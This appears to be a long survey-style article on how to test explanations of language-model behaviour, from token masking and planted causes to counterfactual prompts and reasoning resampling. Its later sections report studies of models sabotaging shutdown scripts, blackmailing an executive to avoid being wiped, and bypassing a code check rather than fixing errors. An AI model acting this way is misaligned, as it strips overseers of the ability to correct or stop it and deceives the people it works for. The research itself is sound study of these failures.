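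In *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024) measured how unusual altered text is for two versions of Gemma-2b, a small Google model: one they had trained to classify film reviews and a general one trained to follow instructions. They called a text out-of-distribution if the model assigned it a lower probability than it assigned to 99% of the original reviews. The table gives the share of altered reviews that met this criterion, as a range across the three attribution methods they used to choose which words to alter.

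| Change to the top-scoring words | Review classifier | General model |
|---|---|---|
| Replace with a mask marker | 0–0.5% | 93–99% |
| Replace with an unknown-word marker | 0.6–1.8% | 97–100% |
| Delete | 0.3–2.3% | 20–81% |
| Have another model write fluent replacements | 0.4–2.0% | 1.3–11% |

The classifier's low figures do not prove that its outputs on masked text are meaningful. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh cite evidence that training a model for a single task makes it less sensitive to unnatural language, so the classifier may simply not detect that masking has made the text unnatural.

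Deleting words damages the text more for some attribution methods than for others, so the damage does not cancel out when researchers compare them. Deleting the words chosen by gradient size made 20% of the reviews out-of-distribution for the general model, while deleting those chosen by Kernel SHAP did so for 81%. A method could therefore do well in a deletion test by picking words the sentence needs to stay coherent.

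Experiments on images support the same conclusion. *AttributionLab* (2023) uses networks designed so that the important pixels are known. Perturbation tests ranked attribution methods less accurately when the altered images were unlike the training images. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) finds that existing tests often fail to distinguish real attribution methods from random scores.

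Results are also hard to compare between papers because papers remove or replace text in different ways. *DMDIntel* (2026) replaces the top tokens with whitespace, Jantsch and colleagues set the top tokens' embeddings to zero, and ContextCite deletes whole sentences. *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (Akter, 2026) therefore treats such tests on images as complementary evidence, not a definitive measure. For some questions, though, the effect of removing text is what the user wants to know. If a user asks what the model would have written without a certain phrase, deleting the phrase is the right experiment even if the remaining text is odd.

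### Tests that favour their own kind

For a single token, comprehensiveness equals the leave-one-out score, so no other method can beat leave-one-out at the first step of a deletion curve, as long as leave-one-out and the curve remove tokens in the same way.

In the RoBERTa experiments, Madsen, Reddy and Chandar masked the top-scoring tokens step by step, recalculating the scores each time, and compared the model's performance with that under random masking. On film reviews, the area between the two performance curves was 52% for leave-one-out, 32% for integrated gradients and −4% for gradient times input, which did worse than random. The best result, 56%, came from a search for the order of masking that harmed performance most, as expected, since the search directly optimised what the test measures. On a set of questions about short stories, however, integrated gradients and leave-one-out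 both scored 40%.

Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, raise the same issue about value zeroing, which sets a token's representation to zero and measures the effect. In theory, this method should do best in any test that removes tokens and measures the change in probability. Huang and Chan weakened this advantage by measuring how often the predicted label changed instead. Value zeroing still came first on a Llama model and second on a Mistral model in their deletion test.

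Infidelity, a measure that takes the sizes of the scores into account, shows the circularity exactly. It removes a random set of tokens $S$ and compares the actual drop in the output with the drop that the scores $\phi_i$ predict:

$$\text{infidelity} = \mathbb{E}_S\Big[\Big(\sum_{i \in S} \phi_i - \big(f(x) - f(x \setminus S)\big)\Big)^2\Big]$$

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) explains that the scores with the lowest infidelity are a least-squares fit to the effects of the removals used in the test. In "not bad", if the test removes one word at a time, the best scores for "not" and "bad" are 4 and 1.5, the leave-one-out scores. If it removes "not", "bad" or both with equal probability, the best scores are 2.5 and 0. If it removes both words almost every time, the best scores approach 1.75 and −0.75, the Shapley values. The choice of removals determines whether the best score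 for "bad" is positive, negative or zero. Such a test can check how well scores predict the effects of the chosen removals, but it cannot show that those are the right removals to choose.

Results for new methods deserve particular caution. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) reports that its method came first on all five measures in one set of tests. But these measures are far from independent, because all five summarise deletion or insertion curves and one is the gap between two of the others. Huang and Chan's own method, Grad-ELLM, combines information from several layers of the model. They chose the number of layers for each model and data set using the same measure they then used to compare Grad-ELLM with other methods.

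### Scores that keep more text

Soft perturbation has a further flaw, which Huang and Chan discovered. If a method gives high scores to most tokens, the sufficiency test keeps most of the text, so the output changes little even if the method ranks the tokens badly. They tested this on long film reviews with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

| Method | Words kept on average | Soft sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
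| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 |
| Random scores | 80 | 0.132 |
| Integrated gradients | 18 | 0.089 |
| Attention | 17 | 0.052 |
| Value zeroing | 8 | 0.032 |

Random scores came second out of eight methods, although they contain no information about the model.

The correction raises every score to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that the average equals a target $\pi$:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

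where $m$ is the number of tokens. For example, the scores 0.81, 0.49, 0.49 and 0.25 have an average of 0.51. Taking square roots ($\alpha = 0.5$) turns them into 0.9, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.5, with an average of 0.7. The order stays the same, and every method now keeps the same expected share of the text. Huang and Chan repeated the test for targets from 0.05 to 0.95 and used the area under the resulting curve as the final result.

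On the long reviews, random scores fell from second place to last in the corrected sufficiency test. Value zeroing rose from last to first or second, depending on the model, and Grad-ELLM fell from first place. The uncorrected ranking therefore mostly reflected how much text each method kept.

Results on the corrected comprehensiveness test are less reassuring. On single-sentence film reviews, random scores ranked first among nine methods on one model and second on the other. Huang and Chan also found that most methods beat random scores only when $\pi$ was above about 0.5. They could not tell if this was because the models need a lot of context to do the task or because the methods put the top tokens in the wrong order.

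The correction also does not fix the damage that removing tokens does to the text. On yes-or-no questions about a passage, one model's corrected soft comprehensiveness was between 1.6 and 2.4 for every method. A value above 1 means that removing some of the tokens changed the output more than removing all of them, which is hard to explain by the importance of the removed tokens alone.

### Answers from memory

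All these tests assume that the model needs the prompt to produce its output. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plausible to Actionable* that this assumption often fails for large language models, which may answer from what they learned in training whatever the prompt contains. For example, a model may still report a sentiment when the words that expressed it have all been removed. Their paper is about the explanations that models write for their own answers, but the argument applies equally to token scores.

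Deleting words from a prompt tests whether the answer depended on them, but it can miss words the model used. Suppose a prompt contains the sentence "Canberra is the capital of Australia" and then asks for the capital. The model might copy the answer from the sentence, and recall it from training only when the sentence is missing. Deleting the sentence would then change nothing, even though the model had used it. This is called pre-emption. Because of it, an unchanged answer proves an explanation wrong only if the explanation claims that the answer would have been different without those words, which is the but-for test.

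A researcher can at least check first whether the model answers the question correctly without the sentence. If it does so with high probability, a masking test provides little evidence about how good the scores are.

Herrewijnen and colleagues mention that the output can also change for reasons unrelated to the importance of the masked words. Odd text can trigger a refusal, removing a comma can change an answer, and the same prompt can produce different answers on different runs. A careful test would therefore also measure how much the output changes after trivial edits and across repeated runs of the unedited prompt.

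### Fluent replacements

To avoid damaged text, Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh used a second language model, the editor, to replace the important words. They trained the editor on texts with 5–50% of the tokens masked, each followed by its label and the original text, so that it learned to fill gaps to fit a given label. In the test, they masked the top-scoring 10% of tokens and had the editor fill the gaps to fit the label the classifier ranked second. If the prediction did not change, they masked another 10%, up to a limit of 50%. The better the attribution method, the fewer tokens the editor should need to change.

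The test used 200 examples from each of three data sets and three different editors. For the version of Gemma trained on film reviews, the editors had to change 32–35% of the tokens when the size of the gradient determined the order, and 44–46% when the order was random. Integrated gradients did no better than random, also at 44–46%. For the general model, leave-one-out did best on the same reviews, but only by a little, with 41–42% against 44–45% for random scores. On news articles, no method consistently beat random scores for the general model.

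The rankings of attribution methods were similar for all three editors. With masks, deletions and other crude replacements, the rankings for the general model often differed. This supports the claim that damaged text distorts the tests, although agreement between editors trained in the same way doesn't prove that their ranking is correct.

Integrated gradients did poorly in Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh's experiment, but far better than random scores in the one by Jantsch and colleagues. The models and tasks were different, and Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh used only five steps to approximate the integral, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from the test itself.

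Fluent replacements can also add new causes of a prediction. An editor that may rewrite "the" in "the film" can produce "awful film" and change the prediction, even though "the" had no effect on the original one. The test therefore partly measures how easily the editor can insert a new cause at each position. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh warn that the editor may exploit shortcuts in the classifier, and they tested only classification.

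### Planting a known cause

Researchers can also train a model so that they know in advance which tokens it uses. Bastings and colleagues added examples to three data sets, two of film reviews and one of comments labelled for toxicity. In the simplest version, each new example contained one of two invented tokens, and that token alone determined the label. In a harder version, the token determined the label only if another special token was present. In the third, the label depended on the order of two tokens.

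They then checked that the models had learned the rule. On test sets in which every example followed it, the models trained on the mixed data were right at least 99.7% of the time. Models trained only on the original data were right 50% of the time, so nothing else in the examples indicated the label. A good attribution method should therefore rank the planted tokens highest.

The table shows the share of planted tokens that each method ranked at the top for short film reviews. Bastings and colleagues tested BERT and an LSTM, an older type of network that processes text one word at a time.

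| Method | BERT, one token | BERT, token in context | LSTM, one token | LSTM, token in context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the gradient | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| Gradient times input | 0.29 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.71 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| LIME | 0.98 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.84 |

The best method changed with the model and the rule. Details that papers often leave out mattered as much as the choice of method. With the zero vector as the baseline instead of a mask, integrated gradients found only 29% of the single planted tokens in BERT. The gradient is a vector, which researchers have to reduce to one number per token. Using the vector's length gave 0.99 for BERT, but averaging its entries gave about 0.4.

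This is the only one of these tests that compares scores with a known cause, and it does not require removing words. But a planted token that determines the label by itself is much simpler than most causes of a chatbot's answer. Bastings and colleagues also used only one training run for each model. Since the results differed between BERT and the LSTM, and between one token and two, they provide little evidence about which method to trust on a current model.

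### Training a model on masked text

Researchers can also train the model on masked text so that it is no longer unfamiliar input. In an early version of this idea, researchers working on image classifiers removed the supposedly important parts from all the training images and retrained the network. Retraining takes a lot of compute, and the result describes the retrained network rather than the original.

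Madsen, Reddy and Chandar needed only one round of training. They left half of each batch of examples intact and masked a random share of the tokens in the other half, anywhere from none to all. On 16 data sets, this did not reduce RoBERTa's performance on unmasked text. They then compared the model's internal activations on masked test inputs with those on masked validation data. A statistical test found almost no difference for these models, but often found one for models trained in the usual way. The test can detect inputs that are unfamiliar to the model, but a negative result does not prove that there are none.

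In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) extended the approach from RoBERTa, which classifies text, to Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model that writes text by filling in masked tokens, 64 at a time. When they trained it to follow instructions, they masked tokens in the user's messages as well as in the answers, so that the model would stay familiar with prompts that have gaps.

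They call an attribution faithful if it meets two conditions. *Agreement* means that the scores predict the effects of interventions:

$$|\Delta \ell_y - \hat{\Delta} \ell_y| \le \xi$$

where $\Delta \ell_y$ is the measured change in the logit of the output token $y$, $\hat{\Delta} \ell_y$ is the change that the scores imply, and $\xi$ is the permitted error. *Validity* means that the model encountered interventions of this kind in training. A mask in an ordinary chatbot's prompt usually fails the second condition, so even scores that predict its effect perfectly may describe only how the chatbot reacts to strange text.

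Training a model on masked inputs makes masking a valid test, but it doesn't ensure that token scores predict the effects of masking. For the phrase "not bad", leave-one-out scores exactly predict the effect of masking either word alone but greatly overestimate the effect of masking both. Scores that match one set of interventions can therefore fail on another.

Steerling's token scores come from integrated gradients, with the mask embedding as the baseline. Only the two ends of the path from the mask to the actual token occur in training, because training either masks a token completely or leaves it alone, though the paper describes the whole path as a series of states seen in training. Masking each token and running the model again would avoid the mixtures of mask and token embeddings in between. The paper's four interpretability measures concern the model's internal concepts, so they do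 not show how well its token scores meet the agreement condition.

Even with a familiar mask, hiding a word may have little effect simply because the model can infer it from the rest of the prompt, as with "kill" in "How do I ____ a frozen process?"

The approach also requires developers to train their models this way. After instruction training, Steerling averaged 33.6% on six benchmarks, compared with 27.9% for Llama 2 7B and 55.4% for Llama 3 8B. LLaDA 8B, which also learns by filling in masked tokens, averaged 54.7%, so masking is probably not the main reason for Steerling's weak results. Steerling's developers used much less computing power than the developers of comparable models, and they required the model to route its predictions through named concepts.

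## Rewriting the prompt or the written reasoning as an experiment

A researcher can change one meaningful feature of a prompt and keep the text fluent by rewriting it instead of masking words. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, which of two candidates was more qualified to be a nurse. Candidate A was a 54-year-old man, intelligent and compassionate. Candidate B was a 26-year-old woman who enjoyed helping people and was good at solving problems. Over 100 runs, the model chose B 74% of the time. When they swapped the candidates' genders and changed nothing else, the model chose B, now a man, 30% of the time.

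A counterfactual prompt is a copy of the original with one feature changed. The researcher samples many responses to each version and compares how often the behaviour being studied occurs. The comparison shows whether that feature raises the probability of the behaviour, but not what produced any particular response.

### How many samples it takes

If the behaviour occurs at rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ in $n$ samples of each version, the 95% margin of error on the difference is approximately

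$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n} + \frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}$$

For the nurse question, the difference is 44 percentage points and the margin is 12, so chance is not a plausible explanation. With 30 samples on each side and rates near one half, the margin is 25 points, so a researcher who saw 60% on one side and 40% on the other could not rule out that the edit had no effect. Reducing the margin to 5 points requires about 770 samples on each side.

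Rare behaviours are harder to study. If a behaviour never occurs in $n$ runs, its true rate could still be as high as about $3/n$, which is 10% for 30 runs and 0.3% for 1,000. More runs improve the estimate only for the two prompts tested, so learning whether gender affects hiring advice in general requires many different pairs of candidates.

Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026), in *Propensity Inference*, argue for comparing odds, $p/(1-p)$, instead of rates. A rise from 1% to 5% and a rise from 50% to 54% are both 4 points, but the first multiplies the odds by five and the second by less than 1.2. They studied what makes models act against people's wishes, for example by hiding a message that recommends discontinuing the AI system. They built 11 test scenarios in which they could vary 12 features independently, drew the features at random, and collected over 600,000 samples from 23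 models. They then fitted the formula

$$\log \frac{p}{1-p} = b + c_1(F_1) + \dots + c_{12}(F_{12})$$

where $F_i$ is the setting of feature $i$, $c_i$ its estimated effect, and $b$ a constant for each combination of model and scenario. Some of the largest effects came from giving the model a goal, creating a conflict between its goal and people's wishes, and telling it not to do things that people would disapprove of. Because the experiment randomises all the features together, every sample provides evidence about all 12. But the formula adds up separate effects on the log-odds, so, like one score per token, it cannot represent interactions.

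### Edits that change several things

A larger sample does not help if the edit changes more than the researcher intended. Suppose a prompt contains an email announcing that the company will replace its AI assistant, and the assistant misbehaves. Deleting the email removes the threat, but it also shortens the prompt, makes the situation less urgent, and perhaps makes the scenario look less like a test. Any of these could change how often the assistant misbehaves. One control is to delete an unrelated email of the same length. Another is to keep the email but change which system the company will replace.

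*If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a guide to investigating why a model did something alarming, describes two further problems. The edit may be incomplete, for example if the threat is still implied elsewhere in the prompt. The behaviour may also have several causes, each sufficient on its own, so that removing one feature at a time has no effect.

Tuning a prompt to produce misbehaviour makes later experiments on it harder to interpret. Järviniemi and colleagues saw almost no misbehaviour in their first scenarios and had to adjust them until some appeared, which they believe is common in this field. Once a prompt has been tuned until the misbehaviour rate is high, almost any later change is likely to lower it. For example, if the tuned prompt contains a threat to the model, removing the threat will probably lower the rate even if threats have no special importance. To reduce this bias,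 Järviniemi and colleagues tested each adjustment on randomly chosen combinations of features and randomly chosen models, instead of on the one combination they expected to work best.

### Simulating the process that writes the text

Even a careful edit that changes an applicant's gender on a CV leaves open whether the education and jobs listed should change too. In *LIBERTy*, Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) answer this question by simulating how the texts come about. They wanted to test methods that explain a model's output by concepts such as gender or experience, which requires reference effects to compare the explanations with.

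For an earlier data set, CEBaB (2022), annotators rewrote short restaurant reviews to change one of four concepts. The reference effect was the difference between a model's outputs on the original and edited reviews. Toker and colleagues object that these effects are approximate, because nobody knows whether an annotator's edit matches what the review would have said if the concept had been different.

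In LIBERTy, the researchers define the process themselves. For CVs, they wrote equations in which gender influences education and work experience, which in turn influence the applicant's quality. A program draws a value for each concept, using random noise, and adds a persona with hobbies and motivations and a template taken from a real personal statement. GPT-4o then writes the text, always choosing the most probable token so that no sampling noise enters. To produce the counterfactual, the program keeps the noise, persona and template, sets one concept to a new value, recomputes every concept that depends on it, and has GPT-4o write the text again. The reference effect of the change is

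$$f(\tilde{x}) - f(x)$$

where $x$ is the original text, $\tilde{x}$ the counterfactual one, and $f$ the list of probabilities that the model under study gives to the possible labels. Toker and colleagues call these counterfactuals structural, because they follow from the equations.

Besides CVs, they generated forum posts about symptoms and interviews with nurses about workplace violence. They compared explanation methods on five models, from small classifiers to GPT-4o. The error in the table is a distance from the reference effects, so 0 is perfect. Order-faithfulness is how often a method correctly orders the effects of two changes, so guessing would score about 0.5.

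| Method | Error | Order-faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Matching, with a model trained on the task | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| Matching on predicted concepts | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Matching on general text similarity | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Having a language model rewrite the text | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Erasing the concept from the activations (symptoms only) | 0.65 | 0.46 |

Rather than editing the text, matching searches a collection for a similar one in which the concept already has the new value, then compares the model's outputs on the two. The best version judges similarity with a small classifier trained to predict the same label. Its estimates were close to the reference effects when the model being explained was one of the small classifiers, with an error of 0.16. For GPT-4o the error was 0.48, barely better than the 0.52 from matching on predicted concepts.

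The poor result for rewriting is surprising because rewriting by a language model had beaten matching on CEBaB. Toker and colleagues suggest that a language model edits a review much as a human annotator does, which earns a high score on CEBaB. In LIBERTy, changing one concept can change several others. Matched texts tend to reflect those changes because they come from the same simulated process.

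The two data sets therefore measure different effects. For LIBERTy's CVs, the measured effect of gender includes the effects of the different education and jobs that the equations assign to women. An employer who wants to know whether a model treats equally qualified men and women alike needs the narrower edit, which changes only the gender. LIBERTy is also entirely synthetic, and GPT-4o, which wrote the texts, was one of the models studied.

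Toker and colleagues also used the counterfactuals to measure how strongly each model reacts to demographic changes. GPT-4o and a Llama model mostly reacted less than the classifiers trained on the simulated data. The researchers attribute this to safety training, but a simpler reason to expect some difference is that only the trained classifiers had a chance to learn the simulated world's patterns. However, when the nurse's race changed in the violence interviews, GPT-4o reacted more strongly than any other model.

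### Comparing effects with the model's stated reasons

In the nurse experiment, GPT-3.5's explanations of its choices often mentioned the candidates' skills and ages but never their gender, even though swapping the genders reversed its preference. Matton and colleagues measure how faithful a model's explanations are by comparing the factors the explanations mention with the factors that change the model's answers.

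For each question, a second language model lists the concepts in the text and writes versions in which one concept is changed or removed. The effect of a concept is the average difference between the model's answers to the original and to the altered versions. They measure it with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart:

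$$D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_y P(y) \log \frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

They also count how often the model's explanations present the concept as a reason for the answer. The faithfulness score is the correlation between these two numbers across concepts. It is close to 1 if the model mostly cites the concepts that affect its answers, and negative if it mostly cites those that don't.

In one question, a low-income man at a bake sale was asking for help with measurements while a rich man checked the oven, and the models had to answer who is generally incompetent. GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet almost always answered that this could not be determined. In its explanations, GPT-4o always cited what the men were doing, which had an effect of only 0.03 on its answers, and never their wealth, which had an effect of 0.64. When Matton and colleagues removed the information about wealth, both GPT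 models frequently named the man who had asked for help. The models had explained that they didn't choose because the question was ambiguous, but it was just as ambiguous without the information about wealth. A more likely reason is that safety training had taught them to avoid judging people by social group.

The method therefore shows what an explanation leaves out, which is more useful than the score. GPT-3.5 scored highest on such questions, at 0.75, compared with 0.62 for Claude and 0.56 for GPT-4o. But GPT-3.5's explanations more often concealed social bias, while GPT-4o's more often concealed the influence of safety training. The ranking is also uncertain. Matton and colleagues used only 30 questions, with 50 responses to each version, and the 90% intervals overlap widely even though their statistical model pools information across questions.

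On 30 medical exam questions, the scores were lower, from 0.30 to 0.50. One question was about the long-term treatment of a young woman who had collapsed at cheerleading practice. Her mental state on arrival had the largest effect on Claude's answer, but Claude never mentioned it. Such results depend on the second language model, which sometimes makes errors in its edits. The method can also fail when concepts are correlated, because the model under study may infer a removed concept from those that remain.

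### The dispute over shutdown resistance

In May 2025 the safety research group Palisade Research reported that some models had sabotaged an attempt to shut them down. TechRepublic's *These AI Models From OpenAI Defy Shutdown Commands, Sabotage Scripts* (2025) describes the experiment. A model solved a series of simple maths problems on a computer. After the third, a message warned that the machine would shut down when the model requested the next one. The experiment was run with and without an instruction to allow the shutdown if this happened. The table shows how many of 100 runs ended in sabotage, for example because the model overwrote the shutdown script.

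| Model | With the request | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 7 | 79 |
| codex-mini | 12 | 30 |
| o4-mini | 1 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0 | 3 |

For o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, leaving out the request to allow the shutdown multiplied the odds of sabotage by about 50. The increases for o4-mini and Claude are small enough to be due to chance. Most public attention went to the first column, because the models there had sabotaged the shutdown despite the request.

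Researchers at Google DeepMind suspected that the instructions were unclear. The prompt told the model to finish the maths problems and to allow a shutdown that would prevent it from finishing, without saying which took priority. They built a similar environment and ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times under each condition. They counted a run as compliant only if Gemini immediately requested the next problem, a stricter measure than Palisade's. Gemini complied in 7% of runs without the request to allow shutdown and in 84% with it. It complied in every run when the prompt made clear that allowing the shutdown took priority over everything else, even when the prompt added that Gemini would be wiped and replaced by a newer model. With the same wording, o3 and o4-mini also complied in all 500 of their runs each.

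That edit also reminded the model to keep requesting the next problem, because Gemini had sometimes stopped acting altogether, apparently treating this as the way to accept the shutdown. Part of the improvement may therefore have come from explaining how to comply.

Palisade responded with more explicit instructions, which told the model to allow the shutdown even if its task was unfinished and to put this above any other instruction, according to Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted*. Resistance fell in most models, but in xAI's Grok 4 it rose from 93% to 97%. Landymore, in *Research Paper Finds That Top AI Systems Are Developing a "Survival Drive"*, puts o3's rate at 23%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 showed little resistance.

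The full study, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026), covers more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models. Some models interfered with the shutdown in up to 97% of trials (95% confidence interval 96–98%) despite an explicit instruction not to. The instruction's clarity, strength and position all affected the results. Models obeyed it less often when it was in the system prompt, where developers put standing instructions, than when it was in the user's message, although one might expect the opposite.

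The exact wording explains at least part of the disagreement between the two groups. In the Google DeepMind researchers' environment, Palisade's clearer instructions worked less well than the researchers' own. No single prompt can therefore represent "clear instructions" in general.

### Whether a vanished behaviour has been explained

The Google DeepMind researchers concluded that unclear instructions explained the resistance better than a drive to survive. They did not rule out a mild preference for staying on, but thought this environment too sensitive to wording to reveal one. Critics replied that overriding a tendency with an instruction does not show that the tendency was absent.

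The critics have a point about the clarified prompt. If a model resists shutdown only when it has a reason to and no clear rule forbids it, then both the reason and the missing rule are but-for causes. Adding the rule shows that its absence mattered, but it doesn't show anything about the reason.

Another Google DeepMind experiment tested why the models had resisted shutdown. The researchers restored the original wording but had the shutdown request arrive only after the model had submitted its answers. If the models had resisted simply to keep running, they should have resisted here too, but Gemini, o3 and o4-mini complied every time. This suggests that they had resisted in order to finish the task, and it is stronger evidence than the result from the clarified prompt. Palisade favors a similar explanation. It suspects that reinforcement learning, in which developers reward models for solving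 problems, teaches some of them to put completing tasks ahead of following instructions.

The remaining disagreement is partly about what to call self-preservation. Some critics fear exactly this kind of behavior, where a model resists shutdown to finish a task, because almost any goal is easier to achieve if the model keeps running. Others worry less about this than about a goal that the model carries from one conversation to the next, because a user who supplies a goal in the prompt can also limit it there. The experiments cannot settle which kind of goal future models will have, since the goal came from the prompt in all of them. An explanation that fits Gemini also may not fit Grok 4, which kept resisting despite instructions that nearly eliminated resistance in other models.

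Landymore also reports that models resisted shutdown more when the prompt included the sentence "You will never run again". Palisade speculates that such dramatic wording makes them infer that the situation is fictional. The Google DeepMind researchers found something similar in Gemini's written reasoning. When the prompt did not ask Gemini to allow a shutdown, a third of the runs in which it failed to comply contained reasoning about whether the shutdown message was part of the puzzle. When the prompt included the original request, Gemini failed less often, but 89% of the failures contained such reasoning. Palisade notes that fiction cannot be the whole explanation, because models still resisted when the prompt made clear that only their computer environment would be turned off.

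### Removing one instruction from a blackmail scenario

A similar dispute concerns a 2025 scenario that Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) recall in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*. A model working as an email assistant at a company learns from the emails that an executive is about to wipe it and that he is having an affair. Many models blackmailed him to avoid being shut down, threatening to expose the affair.

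The prompt also contained an instruction to analyse the situation and what it implied for the model's "ability to continue pursuing your goals". *If we had a misalignment warning shot* reports that when Hopman et al. removed this instruction, the rate of blackmail by Claude Opus 4.1 fell from 86% to 18%. The odds fell by a factor of 28, so the instruction clearly contributed a great deal in this prompt. It may have given the model a motive to protect itself, or it may have drawn attention to a motive the model already had. The remaining 18% also needs an explanation. Since researchers had developed the original prompt to elicit blackmail, any edit was likely to reduce the rate somewhat, and removing an unrelated sentence would show by how much.

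*If we had a misalignment warning shot* calls the removed instruction seemingly benign. But someone who uses models at work would be unlikely to include it, so the 18% is probably the better estimate of what would happen in practice, if we take the rest of the scenario as given.

The effect of such phrases may also depend on the rest of the prompt. *Testing Scheming Drivers on Instrumental Convergence Evals*, a small study of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, added phrases encouraging long-term thinking and independent action to two system prompts. Each condition had 760 runs, ten on each of 76 tasks.

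| System prompt | Misbehaviour without the phrases | With the phrases |
|---|---|---|
| Two-sentence prompt for an AI agent | 78.4% | 55.3% |
| Assistant called Compass at a financial start-up | 39.5% | 49.5% |

The study's appendix shows that the phrases added to the two prompts differed, although the study describes them as the same. The Compass prompt gained a short sentence about the long term and an instruction to analyse the situation. The two-sentence prompt gained a long list of demands, such as avoiding ethical considerations and never refusing a command. Such text resembles a jailbreak, an attempt to trick a model into ignoring its safety training, so it may have made Gemini more cautious. The reversal could therefore come from the different additions, the different prompts around them, or both. A cleaner experiment would insert identical text into both prompts.

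The study used a second model to flag runs in which Gemini seemed to suspect a jailbreak. With the two-sentence prompt, it flagged about 9% of runs without the added text and 10% with it. About 17 points of the 23-point decrease came from runs it did not flag. If suspicion of a jailbreak was the main cause of the decrease, Gemini usually didn't express it in a way the second model detected.

### Testing an explanation by its predictions

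Because several motives can produce the same behaviour, researchers have begun investigating such cases, a practice they call model forensics. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* lists ten cases in which alarming behaviour turned out to have a less alarming explanation, including the shutdown experiments. *Model Incrimination* describes a procedure in which investigators read the model's written reasoning to find possible motives, then edit the environment to test the predictions that follow from each one.

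In one case, Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese open-weight model, was asked to add an automatic code check to a software library and save the change. The library already contained many errors, so the new check blocked the model from saving its work. In 13% of runs, the model bypassed the check instead of fixing the errors, and its reasoning often included remarks that fixing them would be a lot of work.

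If the model was avoiding effort, it should take the shortcut less often when there are fewer errors to fix. The investigators varied the number of errors, and the rate of shortcuts fell smoothly as the number fell. This gradual change is more informative than a behaviour that disappears after one edit, because fewer rival explanations predict it. If the model had misunderstood the task, it should sometimes have said that the errors need not be fixed when it was asked about the same situation in the third person, but it never did.

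*Model Incrimination* then tests whether the model knew that the user would disapprove of the shortcut. A model that knew this might try to hide the shortcut, so the experiment let it choose how much of its work would be reviewed. The model did not choose the narrow review more often after taking a shortcut. This is weak evidence that it didn't know, because it might have recognised the test or been unwilling to cover up something it knew was wrong. The paper relies on agreement between independent experiments because there is no record of the true motive to check against. Like agreement between attribution methods, this agreement can come from a shared error.

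### Resampling the written reasoning

Many models write out long reasoning before they answer, and a researcher can intervene on that text too. The researcher can delete or insert a sentence and let the model continue. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) instead let the model write the replacement. They cut the reasoning off just before a sentence $S$, have the model continue from there 100 times, and compare the final answers with those from 100 continuations that keep $S$.

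Some of the new continuations begin with a sentence that means the same as $S$, so they reveal little about its effect. The researchers therefore keep only those whose first sentence $T$ has a different meaning, as judged by a program that measures similarity. The importance of $S$ is

$$D_{\text{KL}}\big[\,p(A' \mid T \not\approx S) \,\big\|\, p(A)\,\big]$$

where $A'$ is the final answer after a replacement, $A$ the answer after $S$, and $T \not\approx S$ means that the two sentences differ in meaning.

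In one example, a model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It wrongly counted four binary digits for each of the five digits, giving 20, but the first digit, 6, is 110 in binary and needs only three. Its thirteenth sentence was a plan to convert the number to decimal as well, which led to the correct answer, 19. Resampling showed that this sentence greatly increased the chance of a correct answer. An older method, which interrupts the reasoning and forces an immediate answer, did not show the sentence's importance because the model had not yet done the conversion. Across 20 pieces of reasoning about ten maths problems, sentences that made a plan or expressed doubt were more important on average than those that carried out calculations.

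Regenerated sentences have an advantage over handwritten ones. After the same preceding text, only the sampler's random draws determine whether the model writes $S$ or something else, so resampling is in effect a small randomised experiment, and the model could have produced every version of the text. A handwritten sentence may not fit the preceding text, so the model may ignore it or treat it as a mistake.

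Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, compared the two approaches in the blackmail scenario and in one about whistleblowing. They inserted sentences into the model's reasoning, such as expressions of doubt or ethical concern. Some were handwritten, some came from another model or from other runs of the same model, and some the model generated at the point of insertion. The first three kinds mostly had little effect on the rates of blackmail and whistleblowing. The sentences generated at the point of insertion had much larger effects, and in some cases eliminated the behaviour. In the blackmail scenario, the model carried on as if nothing had been inserted after 25% of handwritten sentences but only 11% of those it generated at that point. A small effect from a handwritten sentence is therefore weak evidence that the idea in it doesn't matter.

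A model may also return to an idea after a researcher removes it. Macar and colleagues resample repeatedly and count how many times they must remove an idea before it stops reappearing. They then measure the idea's effect using only continuations in which it never reappears.

Macar and colleagues applied this method to sentences about self-preservation, such as "My primary goal is survival", in the reasoning of four open-weight models that had chosen blackmail. Such sentences were the easiest kind to remove, taking about one to four attempts, and their average effect on the outcome was a KL divergence of only 0.001 to 0.003. For a yes-or-no outcome, 0.003 is roughly the difference between rates of 50% and 54%. Sentences that formed a plan had larger effects. The researchers suggest that the statements about survival justify a decision more than they cause it.

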